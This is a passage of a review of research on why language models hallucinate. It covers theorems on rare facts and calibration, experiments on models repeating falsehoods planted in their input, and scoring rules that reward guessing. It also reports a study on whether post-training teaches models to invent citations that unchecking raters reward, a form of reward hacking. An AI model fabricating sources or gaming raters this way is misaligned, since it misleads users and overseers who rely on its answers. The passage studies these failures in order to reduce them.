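- Optimality: the model gives the best answer that its knowledge allows.

In auction theory, only payments of a particular form can make honesty the best policy for every bidder while still producing the best outcome. Karpowicz proves that these payments cannot balance when the components compete over a fact they all hold, so no arrangement can meet all four requirements in that case.

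To illustrate Karpowicz's version for probabilities, suppose that two components assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the token that actually comes next, and the model averages them to 0.5. The components' penalties are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20, while the penalty for the combined forecast is 0.69. Karpowicz treats the difference of 0.51 as confidence added by combining them. If both components had assigned 0.5, there would be no difference.

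But this gap can arise even when the model's answer is correct, so it is not an error rate. Karpowicz acknowledges that the theorems do not prove that any output is false, and that the first "asserts nothing unconditional about every LLM or every query". He adds that the conflict in the auction version disappears if a single possible answer can express all the relevant truth. A request for a reference usually has such an answer, the correct reference, so the auction theorem does not seem to apply.

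Karpowicz's opening example also suggests that avoiding fabrication may have only a modest downside. In it, a model has information about two countries' negotiations over a trade agreement, but not about what they decided. It could invent a 15% cut in tariffs, or it could describe the talks and state that it has no information about the outcome. Karpowicz counts the second answer as truthful and as using the information the model has, though users may find it irritating. Anyone looking for a source would presumably still prefer it to an invented answer.

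In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025) rejects the diagonal argument because it counts every kind of error as hallucination, needs infinitely many prompts when real prompts have limited length, and allows only one right answer, so that even "I don't know" counts as wrong. He gives the example of an artificial world in which a tester asks for 1 + 1 and changes the correct answer after every reply.

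His own argument rests on generalisation, the step from examples to new cases. Any model learns from a finite set of past examples. In what he calls an open world, the future need not resemble the past and nobody can list all the tasks in advance, so no learning method can guarantee correct answers to new cases. He agrees with Suzuki and colleagues that errors can become rare when training matches later use, but denies that we can count on such a match for a general-purpose system.

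Bowen Xu separates two kinds of hallucination. In false memorisation, the model contradicts something in its training data, and developers can in principle correct this. In false generalisation, the model extends what it has learned to a new case and gets it wrong, which he considers inevitable. He does not accept "I don't know" as a cure, because a system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself should be able to double 1. He also argues that a second model that detects errors would not solve the problem, because it would have to generalise too.

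The arithmetic example shows why Bowen Xu's argument is weak for fabricated references. The system can infer the result of doubling 1 from what it has learned, but nothing a model knows about a paper's subject implies who its fourth author was. If the paper is in the training data, a wrong name is false memorisation, which Xu calls correctable. If it is not, the model has no good basis for an answer and loses nothing of value by declining. His argument is stronger for misreports, because reading an unfamiliar document requires generalisation.

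### An experiment that replaces attention

These proofs don't test how real models behave. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) uses experiments to test two parts of the structural explanation: that the network's design causes errors, and that writing from left to right makes them spread.

Most language models are transformers, whose central component is *attention*. At each position, attention looks back over the earlier tokens and draws information from those it scores as relevant. It has no step that checks whether the information is true. A *state-space model* instead reads from left to right and keeps a running summary of fixed size. Sadi and colleagues compared five pairs of base models, each made up of a Pythia attention model and a Mamba state-space model of similar size. Both families learned from the same collection of text, split into tokens in the same way.

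The design made no visible difference to how well the models recalled facts from memory. The largest pair, with 2.8 billion weights each, answered 200 difficult factual questions without supporting text. Each model got three right, and both gave a wrong answer on 182. With scores this low, the test could easily miss a small effect of attention, but it doesn't support the idea that attention is why models lack facts.

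The design mattered a great deal when the model's input contained a falsehood. Sadi and colleagues took 111 facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and who wrote well-known books. They put a false version of each, such as Sydney as the capital of Australia, among unrelated true statements, and then asked the model about that fact. The texts had 9 or 31 lines, with the false statement first, in the middle or last, which gave 666 questions per model.

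| Approximate size (weights) | Attention model repeats the falsehood | State-space model repeats the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 97% | 64% |
| 0.8–1 billion | 98% | 81% |
| 1.4 billion | 97% | 28% |
| 2.8 billion | 98% | 85% |

The table leaves out the smallest pair because those models often failed to pick up the planted statement. Four attention models from other families behaved like Pythia. The Mamba models could usually use a planted fact that was true and new to them. The 2.8-billion-parameter model, for example, repeated seven of eight such facts from the longer texts. The gap also remained when Sadi and colleagues counted only facts that both models in a pair already knew. So neither a failure to read the planted text nor a difference in prior knowledge explains the whole gap.

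Still, attention may not be the only cause. The two families differ in other parts of the network and in their training settings, and Mamba's results go from 81% to 28% and then to 85% as model size changes. State-space models are also known to be weaker at copying from a text, so they may have read a planted statement less reliably when it conflicted with stored information.

It is also debatable whether repeating the falsehood was an error. Before each question the model saw two worked examples that asked for answers only from the text. A model that replied "Sydney" was following that instruction, while one that replied "Canberra" named the correct capital but misreported the document. The attention models' behaviour is mostly helpful to someone who wants an accurate account of a source, but it becomes dangerous when the source is wrong or retrieval brings in a bad page.

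### What happens after the first wrong fact

In the second experiment, Sadi and colleagues tested whether an early mistake commits a model to later ones. Three post-trained models (GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B) each answered 200 difficult questions. They analyzed 111 answers in which a model stated a wrong fact and then built at least one further claim on it. ALLaM, the smallest of the three, produced 72 of them.

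The researchers replaced the first wrong fact with the correct one and let the model continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Taken alone, this might suggest that the model had learned the correct facts and that its first mistake caused the later ones.

Two controls count against that reading. When the researchers inserted a different wrong fact, later errors fell about as much as when they inserted the correct one. Among answers where the model accepted both replacements, 39% still contained a later error after the wrong fact and 45% after the correct fact, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers asked the question again on its own, the models got only 2 of the 111 right, so in nearly all these cases the models had shown no sign of knowing the answer.

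It is unclear why any replacement should help. A new fact may prevent later claims that depended on the old one. The later claims may also have been separate inventions that the model happened not to repeat. The researchers had picked answers in which further claims followed the mistake, which probably contributed as well, because a fresh continuation would tend to contain fewer such claims. A study of facts that the models do know could give a different result, and Sadi and colleagues suggest one as the next step.

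They conclude that the structural explanation holds in a narrower form. Attention, the part of the network that combines information across the text, affects whether a falsehood in the context window reaches the answer. The claims a model has already written also affect what it writes next. But on obscure questions, the first error comes from missing knowledge, not from attention or a truth the model has suppressed. That fits the coauthor example, in which the wrong names appear where the model has stored too little, and the later names follow from the earlier ones.

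Neither experiment isolates the effect of next-token prediction, because Pythia and Mamba were both trained with it. Their equal failure at recall could come from that objective, from too few mentions of the facts in the training text, or from the small size of the models. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train the same network on the same text with a different objective and count how often it supplies a name when it cannot recall the right one.

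## The view that rare facts and exam-style scoring cause the guessing

Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang have a two-part explanation for why a model that has not stored the right name usually writes a wrong one instead of stopping. They argue that pretraining leaves a model unable to tell true from false on facts it has rarely seen, and that the usual tests of models then reward a guess over "I don't know". Their preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, appeared in 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Kalai, Nachum and Zhang did the work at OpenAI, while Vempala is at the Georgia Institute of Technology. OpenAI has an interest in the conclusion that developers can fix hallucination, but anyone can check the proofs.

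### Why writing true statements is harder than recognising them

A model that writes only true statements about birthdays must in some sense be able to sort true ones from false ones. Kalai and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. It compares how often a model writes errors with how often it fails at a simpler task: deciding whether a given statement is valid. The theorem uses these quantities:

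- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
- p is the distribution from which the training text comes. It contains no errors.
- err is the probability that the model writes a text from E.
- m is the model's misclassification rate on the simpler task. Half the test items are valid texts drawn from p, and half are errors picked evenly from E. The model "accepts" a text as valid if it would write that text with a probability above 1/|E|.
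- δ measures calibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it accepts and the total that p gives to the same texts.

Theorem 1 then reads:

err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Suppose the only valid text is the correct birthday of the invented historian Anna Keller, and the model knows nothing about her. It gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half the test, so m is 1/2. It accepts nothing, so δ is 0. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the actual rate, 364/365, is almost the same.

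The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. If the model accepts a false text, it writes that text with a probability above 1/|E|, while the text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so each such mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to m. If the model rejects valid texts, the proof uses the fact that a calibrated model gives rejected texts about as much total probability as p does. Valid texts can hold only a little of this probability, at most 1/|E| each, so the rest must go to errors.

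A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. Such a model is a very poor predictor of text because it puts all its probability on a reply that hardly occurs in p, so δ is close to 1 and the bound falls to zero or below.

Pretraining works against that escape. Suppose a model gives the texts it accepts a total probability of 70%, while p gives them 60%. Scaling those probabilities down would reduce the training loss, so a training procedure that can make this adjustment will tend to make it. Kalai and colleagues point out that pretrained models are often well calibrated, and that post-trained models may not be. The theorem therefore implies little about a finished chatbot, whose δ may be large. A poorly calibrated model can be accurate but need not be, since one that always gives the same wrong date also has a δ of about 1.

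This theorem concerns the training objective, which is one of the three meanings of "structural". In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues stress that it applies to any model fitted to the distribution of text, whether or not the model writes one word at a time. The theorem assumes nothing about attention. Unlike the diagonal argument, it allows for a program that makes no mistakes. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers using a calculator and a list of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

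### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn to reject a misspelling it has never seen because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern that it could learn from people's names. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala proved that for facts of this kind, a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. The newer theorem adds questions and the option of answering "I don't know".

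The bound builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose someone writes down 100 references while reading, and 20 of them are to works that come up only once. The chance that the next reference will be to a work not yet on the list is roughly 20%. Likewise, if 20% of a model's training examples are facts that occur once, about 20% of future questions will concern facts that were not in its training data.

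Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, s. With N training examples, and a probability of at least 99%, the theorem gives:

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If s is 20% and there are 100 million examples, the two middle terms subtract about 2 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model errs at least 18% of the time. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum drops to about 8%.

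The figure of 20% is also close to the lowest error rate that a calibrated model can achieve in the worst case. Kalai and colleagues describe a learner that memorises every answer it has seen and picks at random for the others. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most about 20.1%. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves the lower bound. Training reveals nothing about an unseen answer, so the proof can treat that answer as if it were picked at random after training, which means no model can anticipate it.

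The singleton rate is a share of all mentions, not of distinct works. If the other 80 references on the reader's list were to ten works cited eight times each, 20 of the 30 works would be singletons, but the rate would still be 20%. The error rate weights questions the same way, which assumes that people ask about a fact roughly as often as writers mention it. Someone who asks mainly about obscure papers should therefore expect more errors than the bound suggests.

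The theorem makes several idealised assumptions:

- The training text contains no errors.
- Each question has one correct answer, and there is one way to write it.
- Each correct answer is random, with every possibility equally likely, and has no connection with the answers to other questions.
- "I don't know" is always a valid reply.
- The training examples are questions with replies, and later questions come from the same distribution.

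Kalai and colleagues expect more errors if the training text contains mistakes, if a fact has several wordings, or if users' questions differ from the training examples. However, assuming that facts are random leads to an overestimate of errors, because real references contain patterns. For example, a paper's subject helps predict which journal published it.

In the theorem's setting, adding admissions of ignorance to the training text would not eliminate the guessing. If writers answer a certain question 70% of the time and otherwise say they don't know, a calibrated model that never saw the answer will also decline 30% of the time and guess the other 70%.

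### Whether this explains fabricated references

For references, the bound implies that if 20% of those in the training text are to works that appear there only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of references wrong. But Kalai and colleagues doubt that rare facts are the main cause of these errors. Authors publicise their work, so a paper usually appears in several places, such as a CV, a personal web page and other papers' reference lists. They therefore expect a low singleton rate for references, yet models often fabricate them.

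Their alternative explanation is that the model poorly represents the text it was trained on. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database filled from the same text. A related theorem shows that a model must write errors if no setting of its weights would let it distinguish valid texts from errors. They illustrate this with an old type of model that predicts each word from only the previous two. In both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", those two words are "out of". The model therefore cannot distinguish when "her mind" should follow from when "his mind" should, and it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

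Such cases call for a better model. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it always answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and reliably counted one D. If poor representation causes fabricated references, larger models should fabricate less, and in the tests described earlier they generally did.

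Rare facts may still explain some faults in references, such as invented coauthors, since coauthors' names probably appear less often than the title. The link between a particular claim and a work that supports it may also be rare, appearing in a single article even if the work is famous. A model that guessed the link wrongly would cite a real work for something it doesn't say. Kalai and colleagues don't measure singleton rates for references, so it is unclear how far the bound applies to them.

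### An experiment that varies how often facts appear

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the earlier bound by controlling how many facts appear only once in the training data. They call these facts monofacts. They began with bigram models, simple language models that choose each item based only on the one before it. Each training example was a film record listing an actor, a co-star, the title, the director, the genre and the year. A bigram model can start with one film, reach a director who made several, and finish with another film's genre and year.

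Each model trained on 10,000 records and then generated 10,000 of its own. As the share of monofacts rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This slope of about one half is consistent with the theorem because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the share of monofacts.

Miao and Kearns then repeated a small part of the training data, in some cases only 5%. This made the models overconfident about the repeated facts, and so less well calibrated. Hallucination fell by up to 40% without a loss of accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. They also experimented with transformers trained further on short biographies, so the evidence is not confined to bigram models.

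The results are good evidence that how often facts appear in the training data affects hallucination, and they suggest that developers could reduce hallucination by changing that data. They don't show how large the effect would be in a commercial model. Repetition also seems likely to help most when the prompt leaves the topic open, because the model can then use facts it has learned well, which it can't do when a user asks for one obscure paper. The test's independence is also limited, because *PNAS*, which published it in February 2026, lists as reviewers "A.K." of OpenAI and "S.S.V." of Georgia Tech, initials and affiliations that match Kalai's and Vempala's.

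### Why tests reward a guess

Developers could use post-training to make a model decline when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model gives a reference that is 30% likely to be right, it earns 0.3 points on average, and if it declines, it earns none. Guessing has the higher expected score even when the chance of being right is very small.

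A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and "I don't know" scores 0. An answer with probability q of being right then has an expected score of q − (1 − q)L, which is above zero only if q is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Cost of an error (L) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score, reference 30% likely to be right | Expected score, reference 80% likely to be right |
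|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests used in prominent model rankings, including SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam for expert knowledge. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which marks replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A fair reply with factual errors can earn 5 or 6 there, while a reply that doesn't help the user earns 3 or 4, so an honest "I don't know" may well score lower than an answer with errors. Language models mark several of the ten tests, and they sometimes accept long wrong answers.

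Accuracy alone can mislead, as two OpenAI models show. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released with *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024).

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
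| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without instructions, o4-mini answers more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini scores slightly higher, so its lower accuracy without instructions was not due to knowing less.

The figures also suggest that GPT-5-mini mostly declined questions it would have answered wrongly. About 43% of the answers it gave without instructions were correct. Telling it to guess added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 of wrong ones, so only about 9% of the extra answers were correct. This is a rough estimate, because the instruction may also have changed answers that the model would have given anyway. Still, GPT-5-mini chose which questions to decline much better than Claude Opus 4.8 did in the test of biomedical references.

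The survey shows that the incentive exists, but not how much it has shaped any model. To measure that, researchers would have to train the same base model under two scoring rules and compare the results, which Kalai and colleagues did not do. Developers can also release a model that often declines to answer, despite its lower accuracy score, as OpenAI did with GPT-5-mini. The argument is still plausible, because developers choose data, designs and training methods partly by their effect on test scores. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, warns that models will keep learning to guess as long as the main scoreboards reward guessing.

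Some scoreboards have started to change. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, includes AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in its main index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes an earlier version of the index, in which this test contributed one score for accuracy and another for avoiding hallucination.

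### Telling the model what an error costs

Different users would set different penalties for wrong answers, so if the model isn't told the penalty, one that often declines to answer will do better on some tests and one that guesses more will do better on others. Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" questions, which state the scoring rule. A single model could then do well under every rule by declining more often when the penalty is higher, much as students guess less when an exam penalizes wrong answers.

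The scoring rule may reward declining instead of penalizing errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0.75 and an error earns 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing the results by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, so this rule is equivalent to a 3-point penalty for errors.

Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on four leading models in February 2026 to see whether open-rubric questions would encourage developers to reduce hallucination. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those from a simple consistency check, in which the model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise it declines to answer. Each table cell gives the average score without the check and then with it.

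| Model | Rule not stated, errors cost 0 | Rule not stated, errors cost 1 | Rule stated, errors cost 0 | Rule stated, errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

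(The notes to the experiment's code, *Reproducing the experiments*, give the second model as GPT-5.2.)

The "errors cost 0" score is the share of right answers, and that score minus the "errors cost 1" score is the share of wrong answers. When the question stated no rule, the check cut GPT-5's errors from about 44% to 14% of questions, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Plain accuracy reflects only the drop in right answers, so a developer who cares about that score has a reason to leave the check out.

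When the rule was stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. The result at zero penalty is weaker support, however, because the procedure was different. Declining to answer makes no sense when errors carry no penalty, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers, and the small gains in the zero-penalty column come from that choice. The second column also shows that a penalty favours the check even if the question never mentions the penalty. Stating the rule helped most clearly when the models did not use the check. Grok 4's score, for example, rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

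Kalai and colleagues also set the penalty for an error at 3 and at 9, which correspond to thresholds of 75% and 90%. The models generally declined more questions as the threshold rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four had negative average scores at both penalties, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, even though the prompt instructed it to answer only when it was more than 75% likely to be right.

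Changing the scoring rule therefore does not by itself make a model judge its own reliability well. A model might also decline more often just because the prompt mentions declining, whatever percentage threshold the prompt states. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) controls for this in its tests of open models by comparing the stated thresholds with a plain request to say "I don't know" when the model does not know.

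### Whether declining solves the problem

Kalai and colleagues are right that their theorem does not make hallucination unavoidable, since a model can decline to answer. But the value of declining depends on the user. If a model gives 100 references that are each 30% likely to be real, about 30 will be real and 70 invented. A researcher who can look each one up in seconds may prefer that list to no references at all, but a lawyer about to file a brief probably would not.

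Wei Xing objected in 2025 that users may reject a chatbot that frequently refuses to answer. If he is right, developers would have a commercial reason to encourage guessing even if every benchmark penalised it. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of SimpleQA questions, and a general service that declined that often would be hard to sell. Most everyday questions are presumably easier, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals, and a model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask for clarification. Neither the theorem nor the SimpleQA experiment shows whether people would accept this. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, which is that users rarely state how confident they want a model to be.

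The theory has more trouble explaining why a model misquotes a document that the user has supplied. The words are in the context window, so how often they appeared in the training text makes no difference. The general theorem covers such errors, because it applies to any set of wrong replies to a prompt. But it only relates them to the model's failure to recognise wrong replies, and doesn't explain that failure. Kalai and colleagues treat errors that contradict the prompt, such as miscounting the letters in a word, mainly as signs of a poor model.

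The scoring argument can explain some invented quotations. If a user asks for a quotation that the document does not contain, a careless marker may give credit for an invented one but none for saying that the quotation is absent. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that a model with web search still gains by guessing whenever the search finds nothing useful. But when the document does contain the passage, copying it exactly is the best strategy under any of these scoring rules, so a reward for guessing cannot explain why a model changes the words.

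## The view that post-training teaches models to supply sources they do not have

On one view, post-training teaches a model that a good answer has sources, but not that the sources must exist. This could explain why models of similar size differ so much in how often they fabricate sources, which neither next-token prediction nor the rarity of some facts explains.

The argument begins with preference training, in which a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The rater can see at a glance that an answer has references, but looking one up takes minutes. To a rater who doesn't check, two invented references look as good as two real ones, and better than an admission that the model has none.

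Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters compare an answer containing fabricated references with a candid answer that has none. Raters who miss the fabrication prefer the answer with references 70% of the time, and raters who notice it always choose the candid one. If raters notice a share c of fabrications, the answer with fabricated references wins 0.7 × (1 − c) of the comparisons. If c is below about 29%, that is more than half, and training on the raters' choices favours fabrication. This incentive is stronger than in exam-style scoring, where a wrong answer earns no more than "I don't know", because an unnoticed fabrication can score higher than the honest answer.

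### Learning to invent from accurate examples

In a 2023 lecture at Berkeley, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman made an older version of the argument that doesn't depend on careless raters. He argued that imitation alone can teach a model to make things up. Suppose an expert writes an example answer that cites a real but little-known article, and the model has stored nothing about it. Training still pushes the model to produce the citation. The model may learn that such questions call for an author, a title and a year, and then supply all three when it has nothing to base them on.

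The expert cannot easily avoid this, because nobody can see from outside which articles the model has stored. The expert can also make the opposite mistake, since an example that says "I don't know" about something the model does know teaches it to withhold an answer. Schulman thought reinforcement learning could help. It scores the model's own answers, so it can reward the model for answering when it is right and for holding back when it would be wrong.

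Gekhman and colleagues (2024) tested part of this argument in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned a model on short factual questions and varied how many of the answers were new to it. The model learned new answers more slowly than those it could already give at least some of the time. As it learned the new answers, it made more errors on questions it could answer before. Stopping the training early avoided most of these added errors. The experiment supports Schulman's mechanism for short answers, but it did not involve references.

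### A test on models from each stage of training

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, studied references directly. "Reward hacking" means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Naboulsi registered the predictions and the planned analysis before querying any model.

The test had 900 questions, 300 each on US federal case law, medicine and other academic literature. In each field, 100 questions concerned well-known works, 100 concerned real but obscure works with 2 to 49 citations, and 100 concerned works that do not exist. To check that the works in the last group did not exist, Naboulsi searched four databases and rejected any question that came close to a real title.

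The main analysis used twelve open models in three series: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and with 70 billion weights, both post-trained by the Allen Institute for AI under the name Tülu 3, and the institute's own OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each series includes the base model and three later versions:

- The supervised version has learned to imitate example answers.
- The preference-trained version has also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.
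- The final version is the one that the institute released as finished. For Tülu 3, the last stage used rewards for results that a program can check.

Every model answered every question under four prompts, producing 43,200 answers. One prompt was the question alone. The others added a request for at least two academic citations, an invitation to admit uncertainty rather than guess, or a request for at least three detailed paragraphs with no mention of sources. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated reference, so the figures below are shares of answers, not of references. Answers without references counted as free of fabrication.

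### What a request for citations does

Asking for citations raised the share of answers with a fabricated reference from 34.2% to 73.7% in the post-trained models and lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in the base models. These estimates come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between questions and between language models. The raw shares moved in the same directions, from 39.5% to 68.9% in the post-trained models and from 15.8% to 2.5% in the base models.

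When Naboulsi asked the post-trained models for a long answer without mentioning sources, about 45% of answers contained a fabrication, some 28 percentage points fewer than when the prompt asked for citations. The extra room for references in a longer answer therefore does not fully explain the rise.

The fall in the base models is less certain, because one of the three models Naboulsi later added, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, behaved like a post-trained model.

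| Base model | Answers with a fabrication, question alone | Answers with a fabrication, citations requested |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 47.8% | 71.7% |

When all fifteen models are included, the base models' estimated share barely changed, from 11.9% to 10.1%, while the post-trained models' share still rose from 35.2% to 74.9%. Naboulsi doesn't know why Qwen differs. Qwen's pretraining text may have included many questions with assistant-style answers. If so, the label "base model" doesn't reliably identify models without such training.

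The other base models often repeated the prompt instead of answering it, and when asked for citations they mostly stopped citing. They produced few citations that could be fabricated, so their low fabrication rate is not evidence that they cite accurately.

### When the increase happens

On obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabrication rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final versions (8.1% to 44.8% with fifteen models). Most of the increase came early. Across all questions, the odds of a fabrication were 10 times the base models' odds after supervised training, and 17 times both after preference training and in the final versions.

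The share of answers that contained at least one reference, real or not, changed in much the same way. The table gives this share over all four prompts.

| Stage | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 21.3% | 18.7% | 5.3% |
| After example answers | 61.5% | 66.6% | 54.9% |
| After preference training | 79.8% | 84.1% | 76.1% |
| Final version | 80.3% | 84.2% | 76.3% |

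On average, the base models gave about 0.2 references per answer and the post-trained models about 1.2. That sixfold increase would produce many more answers with a fabricated reference even if each reference were just as likely to be real. The study therefore shows that post-training makes these models give far more references, including false ones, but it is much weaker evidence that any single reference becomes less reliable.

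The timing also favours Schulman's argument over the one about raters. The largest jump came when the models were imitating example answers, before training on preferences. Preference training added something, but the last stage added almost nothing. Raters may still have had an influence, since developers choose example answers partly because they look good.

### Why the cause may not be the reward

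Naboulsi predicted that the increase would be steepest for obscure works, where a real reference exists but the model probably hasn't stored it, and only a check would expose a fabricated one. The prediction failed. With twelve models, the odds of a fabrication grew 9% more per stage for obscure works than for well-known ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With fifteen models, they grew 7% less for obscure works, and the data were consistent with an extra increase of at most 1% or 2%.

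The twelve-model test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size, so its result alone would be weak evidence. The fifteen-model test had an 83% chance, so its result is fair evidence against the prediction. The effect should have appeared if models had learned to fabricate where checking is hard, but not necessarily if they had a general habit of supplying references.

Ordinary obedience could produce the same habit, even if no rater ever rewarded a fabrication. Post-training teaches models to follow instructions, and a model told to "give two citations" without being able to look anything up will invent any it doesn't have. Naboulsi accepts that the study can't separate the two explanations. Both place the cause in post-training, but they suggest different remedies. Developers should check references if unchecked ones earned the reward, but if obedience is responsible,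 they have to teach the model when to leave part of a request unfulfilled. In the study, permission to do so, given as an invitation to admit uncertainty, cut the share of answers with any reference from 67.7% to 31.9%.

Naboulsi did show that a scorer would favour the post-trained models if it measured only how many citations an answer had and how plausible their format, authors and journals looked. This scorer, a small program, rated the final version of OLMo 2 above the base version in 85.8% of 3,600 pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, that fell to 51.6%, close to chance, so the difference in ratings came from the number of citations, not their plausibility. Naboulsi built the scorer, so its ratings don't show what any developer's reward favoured.

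The measurements have weaknesses too. A language model with web search judged most of the references. Naboulsi checked 150 verdicts from this judge and the database software by hand, and found that the system caught 78% of the fabrications and that 78% of the references it called fabricated really were. No second person labelled the sample. Partway through the work, the judge also became more likely to call references fabricated, though Naboulsi found no sign that this favoured one training stage over another. The database software had accepted many false references as real, so Naboulsi had the judge re-examine 6,852 references. Without that correction, the figure of 73.7% drops to 57.2%, still a large increase over the 31.7% for the question alone. The judge also counted a reference as fabricated if its DOI led to a different real work, which may be only a metadata error.

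### Commercial models

The main experiment tested only open models with up to 72 billion weights, so its rates are not evidence about leading commercial models. An earlier pilot with Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku found that asking for a longer answer raised fabrication more than asking for citations did, whereas the main experiment found the reverse.

Some evidence suggests that demanding citations also affects commercial models. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot, then automatically checked the references against Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references, while those written without citation requirements more often contained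 unsupported conceptual claims.

That is an average of nine documents per system, and "inconsistent" references can include real works with metadata errors. All four systems are finished assistants, so the study can't show whether they acquired the behaviour in post-training. It does suggest that users who demand more citations may get a false reference in place of an unsupported claim, and the false reference looks more trustworthy.

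### A signal inside the model

A model could fabricate references because nothing inside it distinguishes real ones from invented ones. Naboulsi tested this on the final 8-billion-weight version of Tülu 3 using a *probe*, a simple classifier that tries to predict a property of a text from the numbers a network computes while processing it. The probe had to predict whether a reference the model had written was fabricated.

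The data were 4,587 references, 2,363 of them fabricated. Naboulsi trained the probe on half of the references and tested it on references from other questions. Given one fabricated and one real reference, it ranked them correctly 88.6% of the time, where chance is 50%. A similar classifier based on question difficulty scored only 52.2%, so the probe was probably not just detecting difficult questions.

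A probe trained on 4,026 true and false general statements scored 94.7% on statements of that kind but only 43.4% on references, no better than probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. This suggests that the successful probe did not detect a general mark of falsehood. It may have detected how familiar the names and titles are.

These results come from a compressed copy of one small model, and they don't establish that the model represents a reference as false or could use the signal when it writes. But if the network's calculations already separate most real references from invented ones, suitable rewards might train it to use that difference.

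### When alignment training changes what a document says

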